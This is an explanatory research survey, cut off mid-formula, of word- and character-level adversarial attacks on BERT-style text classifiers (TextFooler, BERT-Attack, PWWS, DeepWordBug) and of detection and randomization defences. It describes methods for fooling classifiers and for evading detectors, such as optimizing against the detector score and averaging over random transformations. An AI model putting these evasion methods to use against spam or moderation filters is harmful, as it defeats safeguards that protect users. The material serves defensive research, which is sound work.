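# Anomaly detection and random rewriting as defences for text classifiers against word-level and character-level attacks

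## How altered words and letters fool a text classifier, and how defences are scored

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or sports and business news. Researchers studying the security of such programs usually test BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT is a masked language model, meaning that it learned English by guessing hidden words from their context. Researchers then train it further on labelled examples of one task to turn it into a classifier for that task. The common version has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is tiny by 2026 standards.

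Replacing a few words with near-synonyms, or mistyping a letter in the right place, can often change a text classifier's label from correct to wrong, even though a human reader would still read the text the same way. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is called the victim classifier.

Two of the proposed defences, anomaly detection and randomization, come from image recognition, where the same problem appeared first. An anomaly detector is a model or rule that decides whether a text, or a word in it, looks tampered with. Randomization changes the input at random before the victim classifier processes it, for example by swapping in a synonym, adding an adverb or translating the text into another language and back (back-translation). This may stop the attacker's edits from working. How well either defence works depends a good deal on how the attacker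 finds those edits and how researchers score the defence.

### The search for a wrong label

Write x for the original text, x′ for the altered one and F(x) for the label that the classifier gives. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require two things of an adversarial example:

F(x′) ≠ F(x)  and  Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. The first condition is easy to check by running the classifier. The second approximates whether a person would say the two texts mean the same, which no program measures directly. This condition is easier to meet when attacking image classifiers, because people don't notice slight changes to some pixels. Readers can see any change to a sentence, and adding "not" before "happy" reverses the meaning, as Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking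 Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*.

Most of this literature assumes a black-box setting, where the attacker knows nothing about the classifier's internals. The attacker can only send texts to the classifier and see the label and, usually, a confidence score for each. Each text sent is one query.

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues built for this setting, has since become a standard opponent for new defences. It begins by finding out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier with what remains, and records how far the score for the correct label Y has fallen:

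I(wᵢ) = F_Y(x) − F_Y(x without wᵢ)

If deleting a word is enough to change the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which ranks the word higher. It then drops function words like "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar.

Next, TextFooler takes the highest-ranked word and looks for substitutes in a table of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words as points in space. Ordinary embeddings put "fast" close to "slow" because they appear in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses a table adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move merely related words apart. It takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours whose similarity to the original word exceeds 0.7, then discards any with a different part of speech. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence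 Encoder, to measure how similar the new sentence is to the old one. It discards candidates whose sentence similarity is below the threshold ε.

If any of the remaining candidates change the victim model's predicted label, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The edits accumulate, so a substitution that doesn't change the label by itself still brings the text closer to the boundary between two labels.

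Against BERT on short film reviews, this procedure cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries per review on average. Much of that drop depends on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the reviews correctly. A randomized defence that scrambles the scores therefore interferes with the step the attack relies on most.

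### Other substitutes, other rankings, and misspellings

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, break every attack of this sort into a goal, a set of permitted changes, a search method and a set of constraints. They observe that many published attacks differ in only one of these components, as attacks related to TextFooler do.

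BERT-Attack differs from TextFooler mainly in where it gets its substitutes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, rank words by masking each one, whereas TextFooler deletes it. They then give the sentence to a second copy of BERT, in its original role as a masked language model, and take its most probable words at each position. Later descriptions, including Wang and colleagues', tend to miss that no word is masked at this second step. Leaving the word in place keeps the suggestions closer to the original. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", nothing in the sentence would favour "cat" over "dog". The candidates fit their context better than entries from a fixed table, but they may not keep the meaning, and for sentiment tasks the attack needs a dictionary to remove antonyms. BERT-Attack also needs fewer queries. On full-length film reviews, TextFooler used 1,134 queries per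 text to bring BERT's accuracy down to 13.6%, while BERT-Attack brought it down to 11.4% with 454.

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, differs in its ranking. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. They also allow a name to give way to another name of the same type, a place for a place, that is frequent in texts with other labels. For every word they first find the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability most, and call that drop ΔPᵢ. Separately they measure the word's saliency Sᵢ, the drop that follows when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. The order of replacement follows the product

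Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where softmax rescales the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. A word therefore goes early if the classifier relies on it and a damaging synonym exists. In one of their examples, "laughable" in place of "funny" was enough to turn an enthusiastic review, which the classifier had called positive with 96.72% confidence, into a negative one.

DeepWordBug, introduced by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspells words instead of replacing them. It scores the words in a similar way, then edits the important ones by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. "Artist" becomes "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". There are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters but perhaps only 50,000 entries in the classifier's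 dictionary, so a random misspelling almost never matches another real word. The older classifiers that Gao and colleagues attacked treat every such string as the same "unknown" word, which loses the information in the original. BERT instead splits an unfamiliar word into fragments, which reduces the attack's effect but does not eliminate it.

DeepWordBug limits its changes by edit distance, the number of single-letter edits needed to turn the original text into the altered one. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30 edits, and accuracy on news items fell from 90.5% to 24.8% under one of their scoring rules. That allowance was generous, because the items average about 40 words and 30 edits can alter 30 of them.

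Wang and colleagues print several versions of one review that show how the attacks differ. The original tells readers that they need no knowledge of music to "appreciate the film's easygoing blend of comedy and romance", and the classifier correctly labels it positive. DeepWordBug inserts one letter, changing "blend" to "blsend", and the label becomes negative. TextFooler gets the same result with four substitutions, producing "acknowledging the film's easygoing mixtures of mockery and ballad". It chooses words close to the originals, such as "mixtures" for "blend", and its coarse part-of-speech check accepts "acknowledging" for "appreciate" even though the verb form is wrong for the sentence. "Mockery" is a weaker synonym for "comedy" and arguably makes the review less kind. BERT-Attack's version ends in "satire and - defaulted". How natural such texts look to people and to machines matters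 a great deal for detection.

These attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and most of the measurements come from BERT-sized models. Researchers still use the attacks. For example, *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack to large language models that act as peer reviewers. But *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic edits to a single text barely affect Jev, a recent decision-making model.

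### Accuracy before and after an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change them; many authors call it after-attack accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. An attacker has no reason to touch a text that the classifier already gets wrong, so the three are tied together:

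robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Wang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 86.2% for BERT on short film reviews and a success rate of 80.4% for the TextFooler attack. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT labels 862 correctly and the attack flips about 693 of those, leaving about 169 correct. Accuracy under attack is therefore 86.2% × (1 − 0.804) = 16.9%.

The attack success rate alone can make a poor defence look better than it is. A system with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has 45% robust accuracy. A system with 60% clean accuracy and a 25% attack success rate has the same robust accuracy, so it is the worse system despite its lower attack success rate.

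The experiments repeatedly use five text datasets. The accuracies for AG News come from Jin and colleagues, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues. All of them are for attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average length | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 20 words | 86.2% | 16.9% |
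| SST-2 | The same, for phrases from film reviews | 20 words | 92.6% | 36.2% |
| IMDB | The same, for whole film reviews | 215 words | 92.4% | 12.4% |
| AG News | Whether a news item concerns the world, sport, business, or science and technology | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% |
| MNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither | 11 words (second sentence) | 84.0% | 11.3% |

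Robust accuracy is measured under a particular attack with particular limits. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5% with the sentence-similarity check and 6.2% without it. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) complained that limits varied too much between defence papers to compare their results, so they fixed a common set. Sentence similarity had to be at least 0.84, and each word could have at most 50 substitutes. The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB, and could make at most 50 queries per word in the text, or 2,200 for a 44-word news item. Under these limits, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 19.1%. Li, Xu and colleagues also count the average number of queries an attack uses, reasoning that a classifier that takes more queries to fool is harder to compromise,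 even if the attack eventually succeeds.

### Scoring a detector

An anomaly detector can miss an adversarial text or wrongly flag a normal one. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial. Recall, also known as the detection rate or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

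Wang and colleagues tested one of their detectors on 500 normal MR reviews and 500 that TextFooler had altered. It caught 409 of the altered reviews, a recall of 81.8%, and wrongly flagged about 21 normal ones, which gives a precision of 95.1%. Its F1 was 88.0%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of texts that are adversarial. In that test the share was half, far more than most real services would expect. If it were one in a hundred and the detector's error rates stayed the same, then among 10,000 texts the detector would catch about 82 of the 100 adversarial ones and wrongly flag about 416 of the 9,900 normal ones. Precision would drop from 95% to roughly 16%.

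Many detectors give each text a score and flag it as suspicious if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The detector in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), which exploits attackers' tendency to introduce rare words, has a threshold that controls how many unaltered texts it flags by mistake. To compare detectors fairly, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, set each one to flag 10% of normal texts and then report its detection rate. (They define the true positive rate in a way that actually describes precision, but their F1 figures are consistent only with the usual definition.) They also report AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial text gets a more suspicious score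 than a random normal one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

Two detectors with nearly the same AUC can have very different detection rates. On SST-2 phrases altered by PWWS, the word-frequency detector had an AUC of 86.7%, and Yoo and colleagues' detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the classifier's internal features, had 86.6%. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the first caught 79.9% of the adversarial texts and the second only 54.3%. The detection rate matters more to anyone who has to run a detector at a fixed threshold, though even a 10% false-alarm rate is high for a busy service.

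Yoo and colleagues describe two common ways to build a detector's test set. One takes the normal and adversarial texts from separate groups of originals. The other takes both from the same group, so the set includes each adversarial text and its source. Both methods keep only the attacks that succeeded. A real attacker without access to the victim classifier would also submit failed attacks, and a detector would have to handle those too.

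### Fixed examples and live attacks

In a fixed-example test, researchers attack the undefended classifier, store the resulting adversarial texts, and then apply the defence to them. In a live-attack test, the attacker queries the defended system itself and keeps adjusting the text based on its outputs. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) calls these static and targeted attack evaluation, and attributes some confused and even conflicting conclusions to researchers not saying which one they had used.

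Fixed examples are practical because researchers can generate them once and reuse them. One attack on 5,000 IMDB reviews took Yoo and colleagues up to 44 hours, so repeating it for every defence takes a lot of computing time. But the stored texts were tailored to a different system from the one being tested. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and gave them to an undefended LSTM, an older and simpler kind of network, which labelled 85.1% of them correctly. In a fixed-example test, this result would make switching from BERT to an LSTM look like an excellent defence. When they attacked the LSTM directly with TextFooler, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

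So a good result on fixed examples may show only that the defence differs from the system the attacker targeted. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) makes the related point that a static defence has difficulty with live attackers, who adapt to it by replacing one word after another until the output changes.

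The live test is not always the harsher one when a defence uses randomization. If the system rewrites each query at random, the scores it returns are noisy, so the attacker may rank the wrong words as important or keep a substitute that only seemed to help. An ordinary live attacker does not know about the random step, but one who does can try to average out the noise over repeated queries.

Wang and colleagues ran both tests on SST-2 with TextFooler as the attack, and a different defence did better in each. On fixed examples, BERT's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 76.6% with back-translation and to 59.6% with random synonym substitution. Under live attack, accuracy was 74.5% with synonym substitution and 36.0% with back-translation, no better than with no defence. They argue that back-translation relies on a second neural network, which a persistent attacker can fool along with the first, whereas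 random synonyms disrupt the feedback that guides the attacker's search.

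## The image defences, and what happened when image detectors were applied to text

An image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. An attacker who can look inside an image classifier can calculate how much its error would rise or fall if each number changed slightly. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. If the attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, the label often changes while the picture looks the same to a person. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, does this in a single step. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack take many smaller steps and correct their direction along the way.

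Anomaly detection and randomization both began as defences against these attacks.

### Distance from the normal clusters

A neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers at each layer. The last such list before the label is the feature vector, written h(x) here. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the feature vectors of each class form a cluster and that an adversarial image lands away from all the clusters. They computed the average feature vector μ_c of the training images in each class c. They also computed a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. A new image then gets the score

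M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviation in each direction relative to the normal variation in that direction. If the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. The detector flags an image if even the nearest class is too far away.

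Apart from constants, this score is the logarithm of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density around the nearest class average. Lee and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it fits the way classifiers already work. The log-density of h under class c is

log p(h | c) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when classes are compared. That leaves each class with a linear function of h, which is what the last layer of a standard classifier computes. This makes it reasonable to assume that the clusters are Gaussian, though it doesn't prove it. When Lee and colleagues labelled images by their nearest cluster, they got about the same accuracy as the original network.

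On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the detector caught 95.8% of the images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. The best earlier detector caught 82.9%.

The full detector adds two steps to the formula. It nudges each image slightly towards a higher score before measuring it, and it combines scores from several layers using weights learned from examples. In a related test on separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, the formula alone caught 54.5% of the house numbers, and the full detector caught 96.4%.

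### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) took the other approach, randomly changing each image before the network classifies it. The system resizes a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels wide. At the smallest size, the image can go in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, and all the sizes together give 12,528 combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining.

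An attack that takes many steps fits its changes closely to one network and one alignment of the pixels, so Xie and colleagues expected a small shift in the image to make it fail. They tested this on 5,000 photographs that all their networks labelled correctly. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, to 0%. Random resizing and padding raised it to 98.3% and 96.9%, respectively. The single-step attack fits the network less closely, and randomization worked less well against it. At the largest step size, accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%. Randomization lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.7 points.

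The method, combined with a network trained on adversarial images, also came second among the defences in a public contest (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). Xie and colleagues report that the network alone would have ranked 56th of 107.

These were fixed-example tests because the attacker had targeted the network without its random layers. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the random layers and prepared images against one fixed pattern or a fixed group of patterns. They did not test an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once, which they called "computationally impossible".

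Other researchers used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people barely notice, in the hope that the attacker's noise would go with it.

### How attackers got around both

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of these detectors in their 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Yoo and colleagues summarize the result as showing that an attacker with even partial knowledge of a detector can easily nullify it. This works because most detectors are themselves smooth functions of the image. The attacker can add the detector's score to the quantity being optimized and follow the combined gradient to an image that gets the wrong label and that the detector classifies as normal.

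Athalye, Carlini and Wagner dealt with random transformations in 2018. Let f(x) be the network's score for the wrong label that the attacker wants, and let t be the random transformation. A gradient computed for one pattern is a poor guide, because the next query will use a different pattern. So the attacker tries to raise the average score over all patterns:

J(x) = E[f(t(x))] = Σᵢ pᵢ f(tᵢ(x))

where pᵢ is the probability of pattern tᵢ. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and the probabilities don't depend on the image, so

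∇J(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x)) = E[∇f(t(x))]

where each gradient is taken with respect to the original image x. The right-hand side is an average, and anyone can estimate an average from a sample. The attacker draws n patterns at random, computes the gradient through each, and takes the mean:

∇J(x) ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(tⱼ(x))

This estimate is correct on average for any n, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With thirty patterns, the error is less than a fifth of what it is with one. The attacker draws new patterns at every step, so the remaining errors also tend to cancel out during the attack.

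The technique, known as expectation over transformation, broke the defence of Xie and colleagues. An attacker needs only an image that fools most of the 12,528 patterns, and a few dozen samples per step give a good enough direction, even though Xie and colleagues were right that nobody could optimize against all the patterns at once. JPEG compression required a different method because its rounding step has no useful gradient. The attacker computes the score with the real compression and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it.

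Designers of image defences now use both techniques as standard tests. *MANI-Pure* (2025), for instance, uses the two combined to test a method that cleans images with carefully placed noise, and reports a 2.54% improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Florian Tramèr later showed why strong claims for detectors deserve suspicion in general. Suppose a system can either label an input or reject it. It labels every normal input correctly, and it never gives a wrong label to anything within distance d of a normal input, though it may reject it. This system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects. Given an input z, the new classifier searches everything within d/2 of z for a point that the system accepts, and returns that point's label. If an attacker made z by moving a normal input x by at most d/2, the search will find an accepted point, because x itself is in range. Any accepted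 point it finds lies within d/2 + d/2 = d of x, so its label is correct.

A detector that withstands changes of size d therefore implies that a classifier exists that withstands changes of size d/2. The search needed to construct that classifier is far too slow to run, so detectors may still be easier to build in practice. But near-perfect detection of strong attacks would imply a classifier that nobody has managed to build directly, so when a paper reports such a result, weak testing is usually the more likely explanation.

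The argument also works for text if distance is measured as the number of replaced words. A detector that withstood ten replacements would imply that a classifier could withstand five. For a 43-word news item with 50 candidates per word, there are about 300 trillion ways to replace exactly five words.

### What changes when the input is text

Text is discrete, so replacing a word moves its embedding the full distance between the old word and the new one, with no intermediate steps. A gradient may point in a direction that would help the attack but where no word exists. Attacks like TextFooler therefore search by trial and error.

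The discreteness of text affects the random defence too. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels doesn't change what it shows, but changing one word of a review at random can turn praise into a complaint. The designer of a random defence for text therefore has to choose changes that mostly keep the meaning, because those that alter it lower accuracy on clean text. But an attacker who averages over the random changes usually has no gradient to follow.

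For detection, it is harder to say in advance whether the attacker or the defender benefits. The attacker has to make fairly large jumps, so adversarial texts might stand out more than adversarial images do. But normal texts vary a lot in length, topic and style, so many of them may also lie far from any cluster.

In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) tested two detectors from image recognition on text. They trained BERT and a similar network, ELECTRA, on several text tasks and attacked them with PWWS. The first was the Mahalanobis detector. The second measured the network's uncertainty, on the theory that a classifier's predictions should be less certain for inputs unlike its training data. On IMDB film reviews and AG News items, both detectors had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.78.

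Those scores are worse than they look, because a detector that flags every text would get an F1 of 0.67 (recall 1, precision 0.5) if half the test texts were adversarial, as in the training data that Raina and Gales used. The word-frequency detector, which was designed for text, reached 0.87 on IMDB and 0.89 on AG News. But the uncertainty detector, an image defence, had the best score on DBpedia, where the classifier sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. It reached 0.90.

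### Residue in the unused directions

Raina and Gales also designed their own detector for text. It starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in feature space along which the training texts vary and ranks them from most to least variation. A well-trained classifier keeps almost everything it needs in the first few directions and shrinks the values along the last few to nearly zero for any input. Raina and Gales predicted that adversarial texts would have unusual values along the directions in between, and they call these values residue.

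To test the idea, they kept only a narrow band of directions at a time and measured how well the text classifier and the detector performed. As predicted, the classifier was most accurate with the leading directions and the detector worked best with the central ones.

The detector computes a weighted sum of the 768 features, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability that the text is adversarial, so it has only 769 adjustable numbers. Its F1 was 0.91 on IMDB and 0.95 on AG News. Unlike the word-frequency detector, it has to be trained on adversarial texts, which may explain some of its lead over that detector. On tweets classified by emotion, a detector trained on synonym substitutions had an F1 of 0.84 against further attacks of that kind and 0.81 against an attack it had not been trained on, which appended words to the end of the tweet.

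Raina and Gales then tested whether discreteness caused the difference from images. They ran an artificial attack on the same tweet classifier, moving the word embeddings in arbitrarily small steps, as if they were pixels. They also did the reverse with images, allowing each pixel only four values so that the attacker had to jump between them. The F1 scores were as follows.

| What the attacker changes | Size of the change | Residue | Mahalanobis | Uncertainty |
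|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in tweets | 3 words | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Words in tweets | 6 words | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Word embeddings, in small steps | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Word embeddings, in small steps | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Pixels with four levels | 200 values | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Pixels with four levels | 400 values | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary pixels | 12 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
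| Ordinary pixels | 48 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The residue detector did best whenever the attacker had to make discrete changes, even on images, but it was useless against small changes to the embeddings. The Mahalanobis detector did best on larger continuous changes. These results support the explanation, although the size of the change clearly matters too. On ordinary pixels, the residue detector improved from barely better than flagging every input to quite good as the attack became stronger.

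### Why the plain Gaussian fails, and how to fix it

Yoo and colleagues found a more specific problem with the Mahalanobis detector on text, and it has to do with the matrix Σ. The squared distance is a sum over directions,

D² = Σⱼ aⱼ² / λⱼ

where aⱼ is how far the text deviates along direction j, and λⱼ is the normal variance along it. BERT has 768 directions, many of them redundant, and in some the variance that Yoo and colleagues measured was only about 10⁻¹². An error of 0.001 in such a direction adds 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹² = 1,000,000 to the total. A typical normal text should have a total of about 768. Small mistakes in estimating the averages can therefore drown out the signal. Unusual training texts cause further trouble by dragging the averages towards themselves and stretching the covariance.

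Their remedy, robust density estimation, first reduces the 768 features to 100 using kernel principal component analysis, which can also pick up curved patterns. This removes the near-empty directions. Within each class, the method then searches for the subset of slightly more than half the training texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the texts that fill the least volume. It computes the average and the covariance from those texts alone, so outliers have no influence. A new text's score is its density under the class the classifier predicts for it. Fitting takes about 25 seconds and needs no adversarial texts.

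Most of the improvement comes from dropping the bad directions. On SST-2 phrases altered by TextFooler, and with 10% false alarms, the plain Gaussian caught 33.3% of the adversarial texts. Kernel principal component analysis raised that to 61.3%, and the robust covariance brought it to 66.1%. On AG News, the second step made almost no difference. (The plain Gaussian here lacks the extra layers and the learned weights of the original image detector, because Yoo and colleagues assumed that the defender has no adversarial texts to learn the weights from.)

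Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, reran both detectors alongside their own, which looks for words that seem to have been replaced. They used the attacked texts that Yoo and colleagues released, with BERT as the victim classifier. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Dataset | Attack | Plain Gaussian | Robust density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 93.5 | 97.1 |
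| AG News | PWWS | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 94.4 | 96.6 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 92.3 | 94.5 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | TextFooler | 65.1 | 96.3 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | PWWS | 66.3 | 94.4 |

The collapse on Yelp is surprising because Yelp reviews are about as long as IMDB reviews and the task is the same. The cause seems to be the particular network. When Yoo and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a close relative trained on more text, the plain Gaussian's AUC on Yelp under TextFooler rose from 66.5% to 96.3%. Testing the detector only with RoBERTa would not have revealed the failure. Robust density estimation worked with both networks.

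It also worked fairly well on misspellings. Against a character-level attack on BERT, its AUC was 91.0% on IMDB and 90.9% on AG News, about one point above the plain Gaussian. It is weaker on short texts such as SST-2, and weaker still when the test includes failed attacks. Failed attacks are common with methods that allow only very close substitutes, and Yoo and colleagues saw detection drop sharply for those methods. But some of the failed texts are almost identical to the originals, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

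### Neighbours and word contributions

Other researchers brought over image detectors that don't assume any particular shape for the clusters. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, adapted local intrinsic dimensionality, the method that Lee and colleagues had beaten on images. It estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a given point, using the distances r₁ to r_k to the point's k nearest neighbours:

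LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

If points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number within distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ, and the formula gives roughly d. A point inside a dense cluster has some neighbours much closer than others, which gives a low value. A point away from the cluster has neighbours that are all about equally far away, so the logarithms are close to zero and the value is high.

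Liu and colleagues computed this number at each of BERT's 12 layers and trained a simple classifier on the results, using equal numbers of normal and adversarial texts. The classifier was 84.1% accurate against a word-level attack on IMDB and 91.4% accurate against misspellings. On the sentence pairs of MNLI, its accuracy against the word-level attack was only 58.5%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy averaged about 77% over all their tests. On images, most published results for the same method are near or above 90%.

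They also built a detector that uses four language models to measure how far a text is from the nearest training text with the same predicted label. It did better on MNLI, at 63.2% against the word-level attack, but worse on IMDB, at 75.6%.

The detectors had trouble on MNLI partly because its test sentences came from different kinds of writing than its training sentences. Normal test texts were therefore unusual, and a detector that looks for unusual texts can't tell a new genre from an attack. Any service whose users change what they write about would have the same problem.

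Liu and colleagues also trained a second BERT on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training examples. The second BERT correctly labelled 70.0% of the IMDB reviews that the word-level attack had altered to fool the first. Fixed-example tests can therefore be misleading even when the second network is of the same kind as the first.

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, looked at how much each word contributes to the prediction. They used Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a reward fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words and the reward is the classifier's score. With M as the set of all words, the Shapley value of word i is

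φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|M| − |S| − 1)! / |M|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other words, and the last bracket is the change in score when word i is added to that subset. The fraction weights the subsets so that φᵢ equals the average change over all orders in which the words could be added. A 100-word text has about 10³⁰ subsets, so Huber and colleagues used a fast approximation. They then trained ordinary classifiers to separate the contribution patterns of normal texts from those of adversarial ones. In one of their examples, several strongly negative words led the classifier to label a review negative with high confidence. PWWS replaced most of those words with synonyms that did not lower the score.

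The F1 scores were high, at 0.96 on IMDB, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2. The word-frequency detector had reached 0.77 on IMDB and 0.63 on SST-2 in comparable tests. But Huber and colleagues used only one attack, PWWS, and one kind of victim classifier, an LSTM, so it is unclear how well the method would work with BERT.

It also transferred poorly between datasets. A detector trained on IMDB scored an F1 of 0.56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDB, although both datasets are film reviews. The best transfer, from Yelp to IMDB, reached 0.71. Huber and colleagues call these results promising, but flagging every text would have scored 0.67, because half the texts in their test sets were adversarial.

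### Attackers who aim past the boundary

Most of these detectors rely on the fact that standard attacks, such as TextFooler and PWWS, stop as soon as the label changes. The resulting texts tend to sit just across the boundary between two classes, where few normal texts lie. An attacker who knows this can keep changing words to move the text farther past the boundary, where these detectors are less likely to flag it.

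Yoo and colleagues tested this by having the attacker continue until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 90%. Such texts lie deeper inside the wrong cluster and look more like its normal members. On IMDB, the AUC of robust density estimation fell by about 3 points with BERT and by 5 to 6 with RoBERTa, to between 92% and 95%. The word-frequency detector improved slightly, because the attacker had to replace more words. Against RoBERTa, the TextFooler attack also needed more queries per review, an average of 786 instead of 625.

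The defender can recover part of the loss by briefly retraining the classifier. Yoo and colleagues did this with 80 adversarial texts from the ordinary attacks, training the classifier to be as unsure as possible about them, which pushes such texts away from the clusters. The AUC recovered to between 94% and 96%, and clean accuracy barely changed.

An attacker with full access to the model can also target the density score directly. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that this easily evades their detector. The resulting texts had more grammatical errors and drifted further from the original meaning, so a human reader or another kind of detector might notice them. Their evidence comes from automatic measures, not human readers.

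Raina and Gales gave their attacker access to the residue detector, and the attacker rejected any substitution that the detector flagged. On IMDB, the attack success rate dropped from 70% to 19%. Clean accuracy was 93.8%, so robust accuracy rose from about 28% to 76%. The drops on the other datasets were similar. The attack was fairly limited, though, because it only filtered the substitutions that PWWS would have made anyway. It did not search for combinations that fool the classifier and the detector together, which is the method Carlini and Wagner had used to beat the image detectors.

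### Repairing the features instead of rejecting the text

A detector only flags suspicious text. That is enough for a company that collects thousands of reviews to measure public opinion, since it can discard the flagged ones, but a spam filter or content moderation system still has to handle the flagged text.

In *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (AAAI 2026), Dang and Ma (2025) move the whole-text embeddings of suspicious texts back to where normal ones lie. They treat this region as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

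Their evidence for this picture includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which averaged 23.7 for normal SST-2 texts and 28.2 for texts altered by TextFooler. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the values for individual texts can still overlap a lot, as the modest detection rates of Liu and colleagues show.

The system first estimates how likely an embedding z is among normal texts. For this it uses a continuous normalizing flow, a network that learns to deform a simple Gaussian cloud smoothly into the distribution of normal embeddings. The deformation is reversible, so the system can trace z back to its starting point z₀ in the cloud and compute

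log p(z) = log p_Gauss(z₀) − ∫ div v dt

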